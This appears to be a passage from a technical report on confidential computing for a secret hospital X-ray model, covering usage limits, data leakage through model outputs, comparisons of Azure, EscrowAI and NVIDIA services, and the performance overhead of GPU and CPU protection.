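This lets the model's supplier limit leakage only indirectly, because the supplier caps the number of answers, not the number of bits they contain. Kiri and colleagues leave the supplier to choose that cap. Their published algorithm puts no date or serial number in the authorisation, so a user could apparently reuse an older one with a higher limit. The count never resets to zero, so the user still could not exceed the highest limit the supplier had ever signed. The design does not cover attacks that tamper with the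 chip itself.

Abdollahi and colleagues likewise suggest building a usage limit into the enclave's software, but they do not explain how the usage count would survive a restart.

For the X-ray service, the company could keep the official count on its own server and issue a daily allowance:

```
allowance = request_allowance(attestation, fresh_key)   # e.g. 700 images
for image in queue:
    require(allowance > 0)
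    allowance = allowance - 1        # before the model runs
    send(run_model(image))
```

The server would tie each allowance to a key the enclave has just created, so a second copy of the enclave could not use it. The enclave would keep the remaining allowance only in memory, so a hospital that restarted the machine would lose what was left and have to ask for more. The server would refuse once the month's total reached 20,000. An honest hospital would need a working connection to the company once a day and a spare allowance in case of a crash.

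A daily allowance avoids a risk to patients' privacy that would arise if the company approved every image separately. Each request would then show the company when the previous image had finished, and a malicious model could use those times to send it information. The company might still prefer separate approval because it would leave nothing to lose in a restart.

Neither arrangement stops a technician who can restore old contents to the memory chips, but someone with that much access could probably take the weights directly instead of querying the model.

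## What deployed services enforce and what protection costs

A hospital and a company that don't want to build all this themselves can look for an existing service. These services make similar promises that the data will stay private, the model will stay secret, and attestation will prove both. They differ much more in which restrictions their software enforces and which attacks their makers exclude from the threat model.

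### Azure Confidential Clean Rooms

Microsoft has narrowed the clean-room service built on its confidential containers. An earlier edition of the documentation, *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms Preview*, listed machine-learning inference among the service's uses and differential privacy among its features. According to the current edition, *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms*, the preview covers analytics with Spark SQL, which runs database queries over large tables. Anyone who wants to run inference has to apply and describe the project. Microsoft still tells customers not to use the preview for personal data or in production.

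Queries go through several checks:

1. Each data owner lists the columns that queries may read.
2. The author of a query can set a minimum number of input rows and a minimum size for each group in the result.
3. Every owner whose data the query uses must approve it.
4. The service rejects the query if there are too few rows, and drops any group that is too small.

If a hospital asked for pneumonia cases by ward with a minimum of ten, a ward with four cases would disappear from the result. The query's author chooses these minimums, so the other owners have to check them before approving. Microsoft describes no limit on what several queries can reveal together, so the owners also have to watch for pairs of counts that someone could subtract to get the count for a small group.

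These checks work because the owners can review the query. In this case, the hospital would have to review an X-ray classifier instead of a database query, and the company would not let it review the weights. The documented preview therefore solves an easier problem, because it has no secret code to confine.

Later announcements have not changed this. A recent Microsoft post about advertising still describes the preview as running Spark SQL queries that the participants agree on, and another post lists inference as planned. Apollo Hospitals, an Indian hospital group, said its pilot of the earlier preview showed promising results, but the announcement includes no measurements. The sample repository described earlier does cover a protected model, but only as demonstration code.

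### Azure containers with no network access

Another Microsoft preview, on Azure Container Instances, comes closer to what the hospital needs. It lets an application run untrusted code in a separate confidential environment with its own execution policy and no network access. Microsoft also calls this environment an enclave, although it works alongside the main confidential container.

In Microsoft's healthcare example, a hospital evaluates another firm's clinical model on its own patient data. Each side keeps its own key and release policy, and both agree on the container image and the execution policy. The developer's evaluation scripts run in a separate environment, and all their output goes through the main application, which keeps the data connections.

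The example confines the scripts but does not specify where the model runs. The hospital should insist that the model and its ONNX runtime run in the environment that has no network, and that the main application consist of public code. The two parties would then have most of the sandbox described earlier without building it themselves. They would still have to write the rules for the scores, because Microsoft recommends carefully reviewing outputs but leaves the review to the customer.

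Microsoft is also working on network rules that outsiders can verify. Russinovich's *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* presents a "Virtual Data Diode", which adds the network policy and the hypervisor to the attestation evidence. It is meant to stop exfiltration even if an attacker takes over the service. The slides give no release date, and the talk's product list does not include it. A network policy would not block data hidden in the scores.

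### EscrowAI: the report goes to the model's owner

BeeKeeperAI sells EscrowAI to developers who want to test or train medical models on hospital records. Microsoft's *BeeKeeperAI delivers the secure future of AI development with Azure Confidential Ledger* (2023), a customer story written to promote both products, describes how it works. The developer encrypts and uploads the model, and the hospital encrypts its data and stores it in Azure. EscrowAI then starts an enclave in the hospital's Azure account. Inside the enclave, the model runs on the decrypted records and produces a report. EscrowAI destroys the enclave afterwards, and a tamper-resistant ledger records which version of the model ran on which data.

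The report contains the model's performance and general characteristics of the data. The hospital approves it, and according to BeeKeeperAI it then goes to the developer. A malicious developer using EscrowAI therefore needs no accomplice to collect data hidden in the report. In the X-ray service, by contrast, only the hospital sees the scores.

Suppose the report gives one accuracy figure for each of fourteen findings, from 0.000 to 1.000. Each figure has 1,001 possible values, so the report can carry

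14 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 140 bits.

That is very little for a whole collection of X-rays. But developers revise their models often, and with EscrowAI each run takes only the press of a button. Fifty runs could carry 7,000 bits, enough to answer one yes-or-no question about each of 7,000 patients. If the developer's own code calculates the accuracy figures, it can encode patient data in them. The hospital should therefore limit the number of runs and have public code calculate the accuracy.

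BeeKeeperAI's *EscrowAI v1.5.1 System Capabilities* (2024) lists "report content checking and enforcement policies" but does not explain what the checks look for. SecurityWeek quotes the firm as saying that only a predetermined output may leave the enclave. Neither source explains how EscrowAI stops the developer's code from using the network, or whether a sandbox separates that code from the code that checks the report. Without those details, it is unclear whether EscrowAI confines the model or only attests it.

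Customers can choose between SGX and confidential containers on AMD SEV-SNP for each project. The AMD option is better for a hospital because an SGX enclave has no kernel of its own to confine the developer's code. BeeKeeperAI says AMD's memory encryption also helps protect against replayed and redirected memory. That protection works against the host's software, but not against a device like Battering RAM.

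BeeKeeperAI's strongest claim, made to Microsoft by its vice president of product, is that it can prove "with absolute certainty" that a developer had never seen the test data before the final run. The ledger can show that no earlier run in EscrowAI used those data, but it can't rule out that the developer obtained a copy elsewhere, for instance from a research partner of the same hospital.

The Coalition for Health AI's directory, *Assurance Resource Providers*, lists EscrowAI as in active use by health systems. Of the services discussed here, EscrowAI is the closest to a working version of the X-ray arrangement, although the directory describes its use for validating models, not for scoring patients daily.

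### NVIDIA's design for models on customers' own hardware

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture that other firms can use to run secret models in places the customer controls. Its *Introduction* explains that model developers usually protect their weights by keeping them behind an online service, but many customers want to process their data on their own premises or in their own cloud account. The design therefore relies on an encrypted model and key release, as in the X-ray service.

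NVIDIA's *Conclusion* states that "The model is secure" and "The data is secure". But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes a malicious program supplied by the model's owner, flaws in the inference code, an application that logs the data it receives, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels and physical attacks.

The first exclusion matters most to the hospital because, in this design, the model's owner supplies the serving code as well as the weights. NVIDIA says the two sides agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network routes, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key, and don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code. It also says that high-assurance deployments "may still call for source review, third-party audit" or reproducible builds, especially where code handles regulated data. Patient records are regulated data, so the hospital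 should treat source review as a requirement.

The hospital's own network gives it a strong defence, because the hospital decides where the outputs go, what to log and which outbound connections to allow. If the machine is in the hospital's computer room behind its firewall, a malicious program can reach the company only through a route the hospital has opened. The hospital should also keep the program's logs to itself.

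NVIDIA describes two versions of the design, which differ in who controls the operating system inside the enclave. In the version with confidential containers, a separate software supplier provides the operating system, and the model's owner provides only the container that runs on it. In the version with confidential virtual machines, also called NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner controls the contents of the whole virtual machine. The hospital cannot rely on a sandbox if the model's owner supplies the kernel that enforces it, so it should choose the container version and have someone else supply the public code.

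The last exclusion, physical attacks, leaves the company at risk because NVIDIA intends the design for machines that customers control, and the customer is best placed to carry out such attacks. Attacks such as TEE.fail make this a practical risk. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI among the firms that protect models on premises this way. Their participation shows that some owners of valuable models accept the risk or manage it in other ways, perhaps through contracts or by choosing their customers carefully.

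### The services compared

"Not stated" in this table means that the descriptions cited above do not settle the point.

| Service | Who operates the machine | Does the model stay secret from the data owner? | Is the model confined or merely attested? | What limits outputs | Are physical attacks in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, analytics preview | Microsoft | No secret model; the owners review each query | Approved queries only; for inference, not stated | Permitted columns, minimum numbers of rows and minimum group sizes | Not stated |
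| Azure confidential containers with a separate no-network environment, preview | Microsoft | Yes | Other firms' scripts are confined; for the model, not stated | Rules that the customer writes in the main application | Not stated |
| EscrowAI | Microsoft runs the hardware, in the hospital's Azure account | Yes | Attested; confinement not stated | The hospital's approval and a check of the report; the rules are not stated | Not stated |
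| NVIDIA's reference design | The customer, or a platform operator working for it | Yes | Attested; network rules restrict its connections | The data owner's rules for delivery, logs and network traffic | No |

No service in the table offers everything the X-ray service needs. The only one that documents numerical limits on its outputs has no secret model, and none of those that protect a secret model documents a limit on how much information its outputs can carry. Any buyer would have to add the admission check, score rounding and the query limit.

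The answers in the last column also differ less than they appear to. The Azure services and EscrowAI run on Intel and AMD processors, whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so these services depend on Microsoft's guards and cameras even where their own documents don't mention it.

### What protection costs on a graphics processor

The hardware's effect on speed depends heavily on settings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports speed losses of 1% to 3% for well-configured language models and 30% to 40% for the same kind of work with standard software. Asad and Grunseid, who wrote it, work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that protection slows models only slightly. Their method is sound, though, because they ran each test twice on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 processors, using identical disks, and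 changed only whether the protection was on.

The main slowdown comes from the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, one for each piece of calculation. Encryption itself takes little of the time. Protection raised the time to send a command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, because each command has to pass through an encrypted channel. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step of text generation slowed from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds per step.

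The remedy is to record the whole sequence once as a "CUDA graph" and have the graphics processor replay it. A step then took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without.

Asad and Grunseid estimate the added time by multiplying the number of commands by 12 microseconds. This matched their test of one real service, but for the test program it gives about 2.2 milliseconds, and the actual increase was 3.7 milliseconds. They call 12 microseconds a minimum and measured 31 microseconds on a machine with all eight processors in use, so the rule is better for finding the cause of a slowdown than for predicting its size.

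A second delay affects software that normally copies each finished word to the CPU while the GPU runs the next calculation. With protection on, all other work waits until the copy finishes. One language model lost 39% of its speed this way, and its GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removes most of the wait.

| Workload | Cost of protection | Main cause |
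|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor, standard software | 34% to 39% lower throughput | Waiting for copies |
| Nemotron 120B on one, where calculation and copying never overlap | 1.7% to 2.8% lower throughput | Fixed cost of each step |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one, with the fixes | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst | Long inputs and outputs |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four | 1.5% lower throughput | Encrypted traffic between graphics processors |
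| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight | 2.8% to 3.6% lower throughput | The same traffic, in larger amounts |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight | 13% more time | The same traffic |

The first and third rows use different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the fix. Qwen2.5-72B is nine times as large as Qwen3-8B and takes longer per step, so a fixed delay is a smaller share of each step. In a direct comparison in the paper, the fix cut the time per word from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the speed without protection.

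Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between graphics processors, but an operator can reduce the traffic. MiniMax-M2.7 ran at 94% of its full speed on four processors instead of eight, and protection slowed it about half as much. Longer answers also reduce the slowdown. The eight-processor version lost 14.4% of its speed on answers of 256 tokens (pieces of words) and 1.1% on answers of 2,048, because reading the question causes the traffic that adds the most delay, and a longer answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

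The protected mode also disables precise timers and tools that trace the graphics processor's activity, since both could leak information. The researchers had to turn on a debug mode to trace individual commands. Engineers tuning a slow service will want to turn it on too, so both owners' release policies should reject a machine in that mode.

The study did not measure start-up or attestation, and it took the security of the hardware for granted.

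### How far a small ONNX model resembles this

A classifier that runs on a CPU avoids most of this overhead because it sends no commands to a GPU, copies no results back from one and has no traffic between GPUs. The finding that protection barely slows the arithmetic itself still applies.

Tests of confidential virtual machines are a better guide. Microsoft reports results comparing these machines with ordinary virtual machines on the same generation of processor.

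| Test | Speed kept on Intel TDX | Speed kept on AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| General calculation (SPEC CPU 2017) | 97% to 99% | 92% |
| Reading and writing memory (STREAM) | Not reported | 98% |
| Website | 97% | Not reported |
| Database | 86% (PostgreSQL) | 92% (Redis) |

Intel published its own figures in August 2026, and Microsoft paid for the AMD tests, which date from October 2025. The two sets of tests used different machines and methods, so they do not show that Intel's protection is faster than AMD's. Neither set includes a neural network, but the workloads in the first two rows come closest to the X-ray model, which spends its time multiplying numbers and reading weights. The PostgreSQL result matters less because an X-ray service reads little from disk while running.

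In Steiakakis and Vasiliadis's tests, the DenseNet model took 0.230 seconds per image on an unprotected desktop processor and 0.370 seconds in an old SGX enclave. At 92% of the unprotected speed, it would take 0.250 seconds, plus the delay added by the sandbox.

If the company did use a graphics processor, protection would again delay each command. If its ONNX graph ran as 300 separate commands, a delay of 12 microseconds each would add 3.6 milliseconds per image, or less than two seconds a day for a hospital that takes 500 X-rays. Recording the commands as a single graph would remove most of that delay.

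The defences against leaks add far more delay to the X-ray service than the hardware does. Because the service holds each reply until a fixed two-second deadline, the hospital would wait two seconds whether the model took 0.230 or 0.250 seconds.
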